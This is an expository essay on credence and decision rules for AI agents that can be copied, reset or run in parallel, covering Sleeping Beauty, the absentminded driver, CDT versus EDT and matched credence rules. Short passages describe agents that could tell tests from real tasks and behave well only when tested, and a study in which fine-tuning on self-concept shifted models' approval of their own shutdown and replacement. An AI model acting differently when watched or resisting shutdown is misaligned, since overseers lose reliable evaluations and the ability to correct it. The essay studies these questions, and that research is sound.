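# Choosing credence and decision rules for copyable artificial agents

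## Agents that can be copied, reset or run in parallel

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information, assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its owner can run it on many machines at once, or rerun it from the start or from a saved point halfway through a task, as often as the hardware allows. Each run is an *instance* of the agent. A copy on a second server, a new session after a reset and a run in a test environment are all instances of the same agent. They may all lack the information to tell which instance they are.

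Most formal models of rational choice leave out agents that can be copied, reset or run in parallel. They assume that an agent remembers whatever it once knew, which game theorists call perfect recall. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, but game theorists mostly neglected imperfect recall for decades afterwards. Interest revived in the 1990s with the absent-minded driver puzzle. Philosophers took up a related puzzle, the Sleeping Beauty problem, about a woman who wakes without knowing what day it is. AI researchers have since found that both puzzles describe machines rather well. Anyone who builds a copyable agent has to decide what an instance should believe about its own location, and how it should act on that belief when other instances in the same position face the same choice.

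### How instances lose track of which one they are

The simplest case is a fleet of copies, such as the content recommender described in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023). It runs on many people's phones and loses contact with its operator for a day at a time, during which each phone has to choose what to show without knowing what the others are showing. Whether those phones hold one agent or thousands is partly a matter of convention. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability, raises the question for seventeen instances of the Claude model and treats it as unsolved. Tewolde and colleagues count instances with the same source code as a single agent where that is useful. This convention suits a builder, who writes one program and bears the consequences of what every copy does. The liability article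 also stresses that laboratories make copies easily and that some copies last only briefly. An instance therefore has poor evidence about how many others are running.

Deleting memory puts a single machine in the same position over time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors. People will hesitate to disclose their HIV status or medical history unless the system erases what it learns about everyone it turns down. In the researchers' test problems based on this example, the program forgets even that it selected an unsuitable candidate, so it may select the same one again. People will rely on such forgetting only if it is genuine, and a computer can keep hidden copies. *Conditional Recall* (2025) proposes using trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a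 processor where the hardware enforces the deletion. Inducing amnesia in human players is generally impossible or wrong, but Vincent Conitzer (2019) observes in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that a software designer can choose almost anything between a system that immediately forgets everything and one whose nodes instantly share all data about all users.

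Forked and restarted sessions are now an ordinary feature of agent software. In *L3M* (2026), a design for a runtime (the layer of software that launches, records and supervises agents), a new agent can start from any point in another agent's log and inherit the transcript up to that point. An existing agent can also be rewound to an earlier turn and resume from there. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), a proposal for operating-system support for agents that try several solutions in parallel, allows for agents that create and discard branches as often as once per reasoning step. A language-model agent has little evidence besides its transcript, so two branches with the same transcript are in the same position until something in one of them differs. Asking them which is which does not help, because two copies can hold identical memories and give the same answers about their identity, as *Runtime-Independent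 Persistent Agents* (2026) points out. A runtime can remove the ambiguity by writing a label into each branch, but the builder has to think of adding one. After a rewind, the runtime in *L3M* restores files on its own machine but cannot undo a web request that has already gone out, so the resumed instance may be acting in a world that an earlier run has changed, possibly without any record of the change in its own memory.

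The remaining case is test runs, where the builder wants the agent to be unable to tell a simulation from the real task. An evaluator learns little from a simulation if the agent can recognise it and behave well only there. Tewolde and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in diesel cars detected emission tests. They add that the agent must also forget whether it has been through a simulation before, since remembering one would help it identify the real task. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study a principal who cannot restrict an AI system's options or punish it, but can simulate the task and obscure whether the present one is real. Another agent with access to the source code may also run the program privately to find out what it will do, and a program that is about to act then cannot rule out that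 it is in such a private run.

### Information sets, recall and policies

Game theorists draw a decision problem as a tree. It starts at a root, branches wherever the agent or chance makes a move, and ends in leaves. Each leaf has a utility, a number that measures how good that ending is by the agent's own goals. A path from the root to a leaf is one complete course of events. An *information set* is a set of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows the whole tree and which information set it is in, but not which point in that set it has reached.

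The same tree can also represent instances that run in parallel. Since no instance observes what another has done, the tree can list their moves in any order. Ten instances that choose at the same moment on ten phones become ten successive points on one path.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines an agent's experience at a decision point as the sequence of information sets it has passed through and the actions it has taken. An agent has perfect recall if its experience is the same at every decision point within an information set. Otherwise it has *imperfect recall*, which means that at some decision point it lacks information it held earlier or no longer knows a choice it made, possibly in another instance. An agent that sees the result of a coin toss and has to act after losing that result has imperfect recall, even though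 it never meets the same situation twice. *Absentmindedness* is a more extreme form, in which one course of events passes through the same information set more than once. A program that repeatedly answers the same sort of call and keeps no record is absentminded, and so is an agent that goes through several indistinguishable tests before its deployment.

None of this requires memory loss in the ordinary sense. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an interpretation Isbell proposed in 1957, in which the decision maker is an organisation. Its many agents have the same interests, act on different occasions and follow common instructions, either because they cannot easily communicate or because the instructions must be simple. A fleet of software instances fits that description closely.

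A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each information set, a probability for each available action. It cannot prescribe one thing at the first point of a set and another at the second, because the agent would not know which prescription to apply. Given a policy, multiplying the probabilities along a path yields the probability of the ending to which the path leads. The *ex ante value* of the policy is its expected utility, computed before any instance runs:

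U(π) = Σ P(z | π) · u(z)

Here π is the policy, the sum runs over all endings z, P(z | π) is the probability of reaching z under π, and u(z) is the utility of that ending. A policy is ex ante optimal if no other policy has a higher U.

### Two ways of evaluating an action

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an action by what it causes, holding fixed what other instances do. Most economists and game theorists reason this way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), two players who both cooperate get 3 each, two who both defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Defecting earns it one unit more whether the copy cooperates (4 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), and its move has no influence on the copy's, so CDT recommends defection. Within an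 information set, a CDT agent considers deviating from its policy only at the current decision point and assumes that the policy determines the action at every other point.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) evaluates an action by what the agent should expect given that it takes that action, including that its exact copies do the same. An agent playing against its copy should therefore expect a payoff of 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so EDT recommends cooperation. Within an information set, an EDT agent treats a change of action as applying at every point in the set, including points it has already passed.

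CDT and EDT also give different recommendations in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars into an opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box and leave a second, visible prize behind. CDT recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what is already in the box. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, as does comparing policies in advance. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, connect the problem with copying. The predictor may work by simulating the agent, so an agent facing the boxes should perhaps give some probability to being the simulation. The simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so CDT might also recommend taking only the opaque box.

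### Sleeping Beauty and the driving assistant

How an agent should divide its probability over the points of an information set is disputed even in a very small example, which philosophers know mainly from a 2000 article by Adam Elga. On Sunday a volunteer called Sleeping Beauty takes a drug and falls asleep, and the experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands Heads, he wakes her briefly on Monday and the experiment ends. If it lands Tails, he wakes her briefly on Monday, puts her back to sleep and wakes her again on Tuesday. The drug removes any memory of an earlier waking, nothing in the room shows what day it is, and Beauty knows all the rules. The problem is to decide what probability she should give to Heads when she wakes.

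Her three possible awakenings form one information set. The Tails path passes through that set twice, so she is absentminded in the technical sense. The probability she assigns to being at a particular awakening is her *self-locating credence*.

Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the experimenter repeats the procedure every week for a hundred weeks, Beauty will wake about fifty times after Heads and about a hundred times after Tails. Halfers answer 1/2 because that was plainly the right probability on Sunday, and Beauty learns nothing by waking, since she already knew she would wake whatever the coin did. Both camps can accept that Heads comes up in about half of the weeks and precedes about a third of the awakenings. They disagree over whether Beauty should count awakenings or weeks when she asks about her own case. Conitzer thinks it possible that no argument will settle the question without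 assumptions about the metaphysics of time and the self, because "I have now just been awoken" is such unusual evidence.

He also gives a version for engineers. A car has a driving assistant that takes over only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of doing so. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who retell the story, suggest that the manufacturer may have left out the records to spare owners embarrassment or higher insurance premiums. Half of all drivers are careful and will need the assistant once while they own the car. The other half are careless and will need it twice. The assistant has just come on. What is the probability that the driver is careful?

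Of a thousand such cars, 500 have careful drivers, which gives the halfer's credence of 1/2 that the driver is careful. The cars produce 1,500 calls, 500 from careful drivers and 1,000 from careless ones, which gives the thirder's 1/3. The choice between these credences may affect how soon the assistant should hand back control. The halfer's argument still applies here, because every driver needs the assistant at least once, so a call was certain from the start. If some drivers never needed it, both camps would agree that a call rules those drivers out, but they would still disagree about how likely the remaining drivers are to be careful.

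The same pattern can arise with several machines, or with simulations of one agent, as well as with a single machine that forgets. Conitzer's lecture slides, *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall*, replace the car with cheap roadside sensors that neither communicate nor remember. A deer typically triggers two sensor events and a bird one, and a sensor that has just gone off must judge whether a bird triggered it. Conitzer and Oesterheld add a program that half of all households install on one device and the other half on two, and that must estimate whether it is alone in the house. In their remaining variant, an opponent simulates the agent once before the real encounter with probability 1/2, and otherwise not at all. They hold that one can argue for treating all of these as versions of Sleeping Beauty, so whatever a builder decides about Beauty will apply to fleets and test runs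 as much as to erased memory.

### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein introduced a puzzle in which a forgetful person has to act, rather than only state a probability as Sleeping Beauty does. A man sitting in a bar plans his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous neighbourhood, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, with a payoff of 1. The intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. A program that faces the same choice twice and keeps no record of the first is in the same position.

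The driver's two intersections form one information set, so any plan without randomization has him take the same action at both. Always exiting takes him off at the first intersection and yields 0, while always continuing yields 1. To get home, he must continue at the first and exit at the second, which no such plan allows.

Now let him randomise, continuing with probability p each time he reaches an intersection. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p and gets 0. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and drives past both exits with probability p². The ex ante value is therefore

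4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the value is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. A fair coin toss at each intersection gives 1.25. Under the optimal policy he ends in the bad neighbourhood one time in three, at home two times in nine and at the motel four times in nine. This policy has a higher expected payoff than the best fixed action, even though he usually fails to get home.

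The driver has to randomize separately at each intersection. If he tossed a single coin in the bar and followed the result at both intersections, he would get either 0 or 1, so his expected payoff could not exceed 1. Independent draws let him act differently at two intersections he cannot tell apart, so he sometimes correctly continues at the first and exits at the second.

An agent with perfect recall never gains from randomising in this way, at least when it faces only chance and no opponent. Perfect recall excludes absentmindedness, because an agent that returned to an information set would have a longer experience to remember the second time. Each course of events therefore reaches a given information set at most once, so the probability of each ending contains at most one factor from that set. This makes the ex ante value linear in the probabilities that the policy assigns there, so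 some single action does at least as well as the random choice. Replacing the random choice with such an action at one information set after another produces a deterministic policy that does at least as well as the original.

In any problem without absentmindedness, no randomised policy does better than the best fixed one, even if the agent forgets other things. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to Isbell's work of 1957. They also prove a converse: for any tree with absentmindedness, there are payoffs under which some randomised policy does strictly better than every fixed one. The square in 4p − 3p² comes from the second visit, and a third visit adds a cube. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent gets 10 for continuing twice and then exiting, 1 for continuing three times, and nothing otherwise. If it continues with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p² − 9p³, which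 peaks at about 1.83 when p = 20/27, while the best fixed action again gets 1. The phone recommender has a similar reason to randomise, because an operator who shows every user the same content for a day learns very little.

The plan that was best in advance can look like a mistake once the driver is on the road, even though his preferences have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. If he cannot randomise, his best plan is to continue. When he reaches an intersection while following this plan, he judges it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth half of 0 plus half of 4, which is 2, while continuing is worth 1.

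### The builder's question

For most AI agents, a designer can simply say that beliefs should reflect reality as well as possible. Conitzer argued in 2019 that this is insufficient for agents with imperfect recall, because people who agree on every probability in the tree still disagree about what an instance should believe. He therefore proposed designing how an agent forms beliefs, along with its preferences and the boundary between it and other agents. The builder then asks which rules, or which policy, will make the instances together do best by the ex ante standard.

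One approach is to give the agent a *matched pair*, a credence rule and a decision rule under which every ex ante optimal policy is also acceptable to an instance reasoning about where it is. To a first approximation, thirders decide well with CDT and halfers with EDT. Conitzer therefore suggests that the choice between 1/2 and 1/3 may not matter in practice if each is paired with the right decision rule. He also raises the possibility of doing without credences by having the builder work out the best policy before deployment and the instances carry it out. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) supports the ex ante standard, arguing that an AI agent should care about overall ex ante utility, whereas a person may care more about the self who is choosing now. Conitzer cautions, however, that keeping belief and decision separate can help enormously in complex environments, partly because researchers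 have built many tools for each.

In the third answer, the agent searches for the policy itself. In *updateless reasoning*, an instance works out which policy was best under the prior, meaning the probabilities that held before any instance had observed anything, and follows that policy without first conditioning on its own observations. A driver who reasons this way maximises 4p − 3p² at the intersection, just as he would have in the bar.

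## What the builder wants the copies to achieve

Every instance runs the same program, so the builder decides once, before any of them starts, what all of them will do. Ex ante value measures how good that decision is. The builder can also commit to it. Conitzer remarks that whoever designs the algorithm has a strong form of commitment power and might as well use it. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, analyse players in the same position, who choose their strategies before the game starts and are committed to them.

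An agent that judges each choice separately, from inside the situation, can accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Some Dutch books against Sleeping Beauty need a bookmaker who knows which day it is, and losing to a better-informed opponent proves little. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer constructs one in which the bookmaker knows nothing that Beauty does not. Even though she understands the whole scheme, she accepts the bets if she does what evidential decision theory seems to recommend. A planner who compared complete policies on Sunday would refuse them.

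The ex ante standard also weights a mistake by the probability of reaching the situation where it occurs. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, an agent that remembers everything chooses left or right twice. It gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 for a mixture. Suppose its policy goes left at the first choice with a small probability ε, and always goes right at the second. An instance that has just gone left would gain 1 by going left again, but ex ante the same correction is worth only ε. If ε is zero, the correction is worth nothing, and the standard gives no guidance on what to do after going left. The agent therefore doesn't have to form beliefs about an event it considers impossible. A builder who wants sensible behaviour even there needs a stronger requirement, such as Halpern and Pass's requirement that strategies remain optimal off the path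 the players expect to follow.

Besides the policy, ex ante value depends on a single utility function and a single prior. Both are fairly uncontroversial for a lone driver on a highway but become contentious when there are many copies.

### Adding up, averaging and selfish copies

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) works out what copies should do without giving them self-locating credences. Whenever Sleeping Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. She gets one offer after Heads and two after Tails, and since she cannot tell the awakenings apart, she gives the same answer each time. Armstrong asks for the highest price x she should pay, assuming her utility is linear in money. He also assumes that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless the later copy has forgotten the commitment or has different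 preferences, so on Sunday Beauty can settle her price for every awakening.

Suppose that all the copies serve one cause, such as raising shareholder value. Their profits and losses add up, so they count twice after Tails, and the expected gain is

½ · 2(1 − x) + ½ · (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should buy at any price below £2/3. Armstrong derives the same price for a Beauty who wants to maximise the total welfare of her copies. If she cares about their average welfare instead, the two gains after Tails average out to one:

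½ · (1 − x) + ½ · (−x) = ½ − x

The most Beauty will now pay is £1/2. Both calculations use a probability of 1/2 for Tails. A thirder who considered a single coupon would also pay up to £2/3, and a halfer up to £1/2. So someone who sees Beauty pay 60p can't tell whether she has a thirder's credence or is adding up payoffs across copies.

The maker of the driving assistant faces the same choice. Suppose that handing back control early benefits a careful driver by 3 units per call and harms a careless one by 2, and that there is one call in each careful driver's car and two in each careless driver's. For a thousand cars, half with careful drivers, the sum over calls is 500 × 3 − 1,000 × 2 = −500, so the assistant should keep control for longer. If the maker averages over the calls within each car before adding up the cars, the total is 500 × 3 − 500 × 2 = +500, so the assistant should hand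 back control early. The sum over calls is the right one if each early handover carries its own risk of a crash. An average per car may be more suitable if the maker is measuring each owner's general impression of the product.

An average also depends on who else is in the population. When Beauty averages over her copies and Ω other people, Armstrong's expression gives a highest price of (2 + 2Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) pounds. That is 50p with nobody else and about 65p with ten others, and it approaches £2/3 as the number grows. An operator who averages satisfaction over every running instance may therefore want the same fork to behave differently depending on how many unrelated instances are running.

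Maximising average welfare favours gains that arrive when few copies exist. A benefit to one user raises the average ten times as much when a hundred instances are running as when a thousand are. Maximising total welfare favours cases with many copies just as strongly. Armstrong considers a philosopher who has one copy in a small universe and a trillion trillion copies in a large one, and who cannot tell which universe is real. To maximise total welfare, he will bet on the large universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong finds this acceptable because all the copies in the large universe make the same bet and collect the winnings.

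Utility need not be a sum or an average of the copies' winnings. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, calls it an error to assume that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. Suppose that at each awakening she can stake a fraction f of her money on Tails at even odds. Her expected wealth rises with f, so to maximise it she stakes everything, and she loses it all if the coin lands Heads. If she wants her money to grow as fast as possible over many repetitions, she maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, ln(1 + f) + ½ ln(1 − f), and stakes only a third. Both aims assign one number to each complete course of events, so the ex ante standard accommodates either. Abramowitz also shows that Beauty's best betting strategy is the same whether she chooses it in advance or during an awakening.

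Selfish copies are harder to fit in. Armstrong compares them with two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" and live in different countries. Their creeds have the same wording and conflicting content. To find a price for selfish copies, he supposes that there are two possible women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical except for their names. After Tails both exist, and after Heads only one of them does, with equal chances for each. If Beauty's concern follows her own body, a world that contains only Snow White is worth 0 to her, and the coupon is worth

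¼ · (−x) + ¼ · 0 + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − 3x/4

so her highest price is £2/3. If her concern follows her psychology, she identifies with whichever woman exists after Heads. The 0 then becomes −x, and her highest price falls to £1/2.

These two prices have weaker support than the others. Selfish copies have different preferences, so the commitment principle does not apply to them. Armstrong relies instead on the principle that agents should decide alike in any two problems with the same possible joint decisions and the same utilities. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could object, because the principle seems to assume that the copies' choices are linked. He also doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, since an agent able to change its own definition of selfishness would have a motive to do so.

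### Copies that serve different users

Most software copies are not selfish, but many of them work for different people. Suppose a company forks one agent into two and instructs each fork to get the best result for "my user". If both users want to rent the same flat, only one fork can succeed. The forks run the same program with the same instruction, and *How to Count AIs* notes that instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Calculating ex ante value requires one number for each outcome, but "my user's gain" gives two, one for each user. The builder has to decide how much each user's gain counts before there is a single ex ante value.

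The builder also has to decide where one agent ends and another begins. Conitzer discusses self-driving cars that receive the same software updates, perhaps based on data from one another. Saying that each car contains a separate agent is awkward, because all the cars are part of a larger system. Yet buyers may expect a car to put their safety first and keep their location private, and may not buy one that doesn't. Selfish cars could even prevent more deaths overall, if they led more people to switch to the safer technology. Conitzer adds that the boundaries can differ for different aspects of the cars. For example, cars could make selfish decisions but share all their data, or make altruistic decisions but share little.

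In one of his examples, two cars of the same make meet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each can behave aggressively or defensively. He writes that one may feel each car should be defensive even from a selfish point of view, much as EDT recommends cooperating with an exact copy. The manufacturer doesn't need this argument because it chooses for both cars at once, and every owner prefers a world of defensive cars to one of aggressive cars. It therefore reaches the same answer with any positive weights on the owners' interests.

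The weights matter when the owners' situations differ. If waiting is three times as bad for one owner as for the other, and the program can detect this, equal weights require the owner who minds less to wait. She may accept this if she expects to be in a hurry as often as the other owner. If she is retired and rarely in a hurry, she has reason to prefer another make. Armstrong meets the same difficulty when he extends his theory to agents that are not identical. They can disagree about who should get most of the gains from cooperating, which turns the decision into a negotiation, and he sets that problem aside. As a partial solution, Conitzer suggests asking a sample of stakeholders for relative judgements, such as that saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another, and combining them into one objective.

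With language models, training can also change which copies the model treats as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on short dialogues that defined "I" as the model's weights, the running instance, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. The researchers then asked each model whether a second deployment, identical to the current one, was the model itself. Before fine-tuning, the models said yes in fewer than 1% of answers. Models trained to identify with their goal said yes in 80%, and models trained to identify with the running instance never did.

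The training also affected choices. When a maintainer proposed to shut down the current deployment and hand its work to an identical one, the untrained models approved 47% of the time. Models that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences approved between 74% and 95% of the time. Answers to written scenarios are weak evidence of what a deployed agent would do, but they are still a reason not to assume that copies will treat one another's results as their own. Hao and Ho report that OpenAI's Model Spec defines the assistant only by its role in the conversation, and that Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves open how Claude relates to the underlying network.

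### Whose prior counts

An agent that calculates needs starting probabilities, which the builder has to supply and which may differ from the builder's own beliefs. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a policy should be judged by the beliefs of the designer or a third party, rather than by the agent's. A prior that the designer installs is part of the algorithm that produces the policy, so it is part of what is being evaluated and cannot also be the standard for evaluating it.

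The coupon example shows how a policy can be optimal by Beauty's prior but not by the builder's. Suppose the builder thinks the coin is fair and cares about total winnings, but has given Beauty a prior of 80% for Heads. The coupon costs 60p. By the builder's prior, buying at every awakening is worth ½ × 80p − ½ × 60p = 10p. By Beauty's prior it is worth 0.2 × 80p − 0.8 × 60p = −32p, so she declines. Declining is ex ante optimal by her prior, so no test that relies on that prior would reveal the fault. By the same argument, a builder may install a prior it does not believe, such as one that exaggerates the chance of being in a test, if the resulting policy does better by the builder's own beliefs.

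Marklund and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty a designer can have. The designer may lack facts about the world, or may be able in principle to write down the correct model or objective but not have had time. Their measure of performance averages over both, so it scores the whole process of designing the agent, including the chance that the designer writes down the wrong objective. Averaging doesn't make the designer's beliefs correct. A regulator with different beliefs may assign the same policy a different ex ante value, and the argument gives no rule for choosing between the two values.

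Sometimes one agent serves several people. If they share a prior, a theorem of John Harsanyi's implies that the agent should maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that this rule can fail when the priors differ. Alice is 90% sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. A robot that always splits the cake gives each person 20, but one that gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob gives each an expected utility of 27, by that person's own beliefs.

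A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out the second policy. With equal weights, it finds that a split is worth 20 + 20 and that giving the whole cake to either person is worth 30, so it splits the cake. It would choose the second policy if it applied the same weights in advance to each person's expected utility for the whole policy. Someone who evaluates complete policies can therefore cope with differing priors, whereas an instance that applies the same weights after making an observation goes wrong.

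Critch and Russell assume that the agent remembers its entire history and can pick one of several policies at random at the start, then follow it throughout. Copies that do not communicate can't make a joint random choice, but the builder can make it for them before deployment and write the result into every copy.

### Why an instance might object

A builder's reasons may not persuade an instance that has to act now. The driver who cannot randomise may well ask why a plan he made in the bar should bind him when he reaches an intersection and exiting seems worth 2.

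The builder can reply that no policy anyone could have installed has an expected payoff of 2. The driver gets this figure by assuming that he continues at any other intersection. If he follows the same argument at every intersection, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. An instance that considers only its own move can overlook this, but the builder receives the payoff from all the moves.

That reply assumes the instances want the same thing. Armstrong points out that Dutch book arguments about Sleeping Beauty make implicit assumptions about how much each copy values the others. If Monday's Beauty cares nothing for Tuesday's, the two may make a pair of bets that loses money overall without either regretting her own bet. For a human being, that may be enough to justify each instance's bet. The builder of artificial agents can avoid the problem, as far as training allows, by giving the copies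 goals that do not mention "me" or "my user".

The ex ante standard can also recommend behaviour that looks plainly bad. Conitzer imagines an entity that predicts an agent's actions perfectly and pays the agent $100 if, without the payment, it would do something disastrous to everyone, equivalent to a loss of $1,000. Functional decision theory, a relative of updateless reasoning, tells the agent to carry out the disaster even if it learns of the game only after the entity has decided not to pay. Conitzer calls this implication of the theory unacceptable.

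A builder who compared policies in advance would reach a similar recommendation. If the entity wrongly withholds payment with probability e, a policy of carrying out the threat is worth 100(1 − e) − 1,000e, which is positive whenever e is below 1/11. This calculation counts the agent's $100 but ignores the entity's loss of the same amount. If the builder counts both, the payment cancels out and the policy is worth −1,000e, which is never positive. The ex ante standard does not require a builder to count other people's losses, so a builder who wants to count them has to include them in the utility function.

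## Matched pairs of credence and decision rule

A builder who has chosen a utility function and a prior can leave individual decisions to the instances if their credence rule and decision rule form a matched pair. CDT with generalized thirding is one such pair, and EDT with generalized double halving is another. If the builder swaps the two credence rules, instances using either combination do not reliably approve the best policy, and their errors can grow with the number of copies.

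### Two ways to divide the probability

*Generalized thirding* (GT) makes an instance's credence in a decision point proportional to how often it should expect to reach that point. If the instance follows policy π and finds itself in information set I, its credence in being at the point h of that set is

P_GT(h | π, I) = P(h | π) / Fr(I | π)

Here P(h | π) is the probability of reaching h under π. The visit frequency Fr(I | π) is the sum of these probabilities over all points in I. It is the expected number of visits to I, so it can exceed 1. In the driving assistant case, a careful driver calls once and a careless driver calls twice, and each of these three calls occurs with probability 1/2. The visit frequency is 3/2, so the assistant gives each call a credence of (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3.

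*Generalized double halving* (GDH) divides the probability over complete courses of events. If z is an ending whose path passes through I at least once, the instance's credence in being on that path is

P_GDH(z | π, I) = P(z | π) / P(I | π)

For every other ending it is 0. P(I | π) is the probability of reaching I at least once. Every driver needs the assistant at some time, so this probability is 1 and the credence in a careful driver stays at 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues trace both rules to Piccione and Rubinstein, who called them consistency and z-consistency.

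The word "double" comes from a disagreement among halfers about what Beauty should believe if the experimenter tells her, a few minutes after she wakes, that it is Monday. The philosopher David Lewis thought that her credence in Heads should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. She gets this figure if she splits the 1/2 for Tails evenly between the two days and then rules out Tuesday, which leaves 1/2 for Heads against 1/4 for Tails. Double halfers think her credence in Heads should stay at 1/2. GDH also gives 1/2, because Monday's awakening happens exactly once whichever way the coin lands.

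A Dutch book gives a practical reason to prefer the double halfer's answer. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, recalls this argument by Kai Draper and Joel Pust against anyone who moves to 2/3 in Heads. On Sunday Beauty might pay 15 for a ticket worth 30 after Tails, and on Monday, knowing the day, 18 for a ticket worth 30 after Heads. Neither price is too high by her own credences, but she has paid 33 and will get back 30 however the coin landed. An instance that uses GDH and learns from a log that this is its first call should therefore recompute its credence from the prior, which gives 1/2. An instance that uses GT can reach the same 1/2 by ruling out the other calls.

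### How each pair scores an action

An instance that uses CDT with GT scores action a by

EU(a | π, I) = Σ P_GT(h | π, I) · U(π | h, a)

The sum runs over the points h in I. U(π | h, a) is the expected utility of taking a at h and following π at every later point, including later points of I.

An instance that uses EDT with GDH scores α, a probability for each available action, by

EU(α | π, I) = Σ P_GDH(z | π_α, I) · u(z)

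The sum is over the endings z, and u(z) is the utility of z. The policy π_α uses α at every point of I and is the same as π elsewhere.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give no payoffs for the driving assistant, so suppose that it can intervene firmly or gently. Compared with a gentle intervention, a firm one gains 3 on each call with a careless driver and loses y on a careful driver's only call. Half of the drivers are careless, and each of them needs the assistant twice. Always intervening firmly therefore gains an average of ½ · 6 − ½ · y per car, so it is the better policy when y is less than 6.

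An assistant with GT gives a probability of 2/3 to a careless driver. With CDT it considers only the present call, and the advantage of a firm intervention is

⅔ · 3 − ⅓ · y = (6 − y)/3

An assistant with GDH gives 1/2 to a careless driver. With EDT it assumes that it acts the same way on both of that driver's calls, and the advantage is

½ · 6 − ½ · y = (6 − y)/2

The two results differ in size but always have the same sign, so the two assistants behave alike.

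If the credences are swapped, CDT with a credence of 1/2 in a careless driver gives firm intervention an advantage of (3 − y)/2, which is positive only if y is below 3. At y = 5 the assistant calculates an advantage of −1 and intervenes gently, although firm interventions would have gained 0.5 per car. EDT with a credence of 2/3 gives ⅔ · 6 − ⅓ · y = (12 − y)/3, which is positive if y is below 12. At y = 8 the assistant calculates an advantage of 4/3 and intervenes firmly, which loses the maker 1 per car.

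### Counting the copies once

The correct calculation uses the number of calls from a careless driver exactly once. A thirder who follows CDT uses it in the credence, and a halfer who follows EDT uses it in the evaluation. A halfer who follows CDT leaves it out, and a thirder who follows EDT uses it in both.

If a careless driver needs the assistant n times instead of twice, firm interventions gain (3n − y)/2 per car, so they are worthwhile as long as y is below 3n. Assistants whose credence and decision rules are mismatched set this limit too low or too high by a factor of n.

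| Combination | Calculated advantage of firmness | Highest acceptable y, n = 2 | Highest acceptable y, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT | (3n − y)/(n + 1) | 6 | 3,000 |
| EDT with GDH | (3n − y)/2 | 6 | 3,000 |
| CDT with halving | (3 − y)/2 | 3 | 3 |
| EDT with thirding | (3n² − y)/(n + 1) | 12 | 3,000,000 |

Suppose that an operator runs either one instance of an agent or a thousand, which is not an unusual number for software. The two cases are equally likely, and no instance can tell which it is in. An action gains 3 for every instance that takes it if there are a thousand, and loses y if there is only one. At y = 2,000, a halfer who follows CDT refuses to take the action, although the policy of taking it is worth 500 on average. At y = 1,000,000, a thirder who follows EDT takes the action, although the policy loses 498,500 on average. Both agents know the possible numbers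 of instances and the correct prior, so their mistakes come from the mismatch between credence and decision rule.

The halfer who follows CDT also reaches the wrong limit if the maker cares about the average result per call in each car. The correct limit is then 3 for any n, but the utilities change too. With two calls, a firm intervention on one of them raises a careless driver's average by only 1.5, so the halfer who follows CDT calculates ½ · 1.5 − ½ · y and stops at y = 1.5. With the same utilities, a thirder who follows CDT calculates ⅔ · 1.5 − ⅓ · y and stops at y = 3.

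### Sure losses

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock showed that a Dutch book can exploit the halfer's mistake. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* gives a version in which a bookmaker sells Beauty a ticket on Sunday for 15 that pays 30 after Tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her a ticket for 10 that pays 20 after Heads. A halfer who follows CDT considers each ticket fair, so a small discount would make her want to buy it. After Heads she loses 15 and gains 10, and after Tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way. The bookmaker needs no more information than she has, since he makes the same offer at every awakening.

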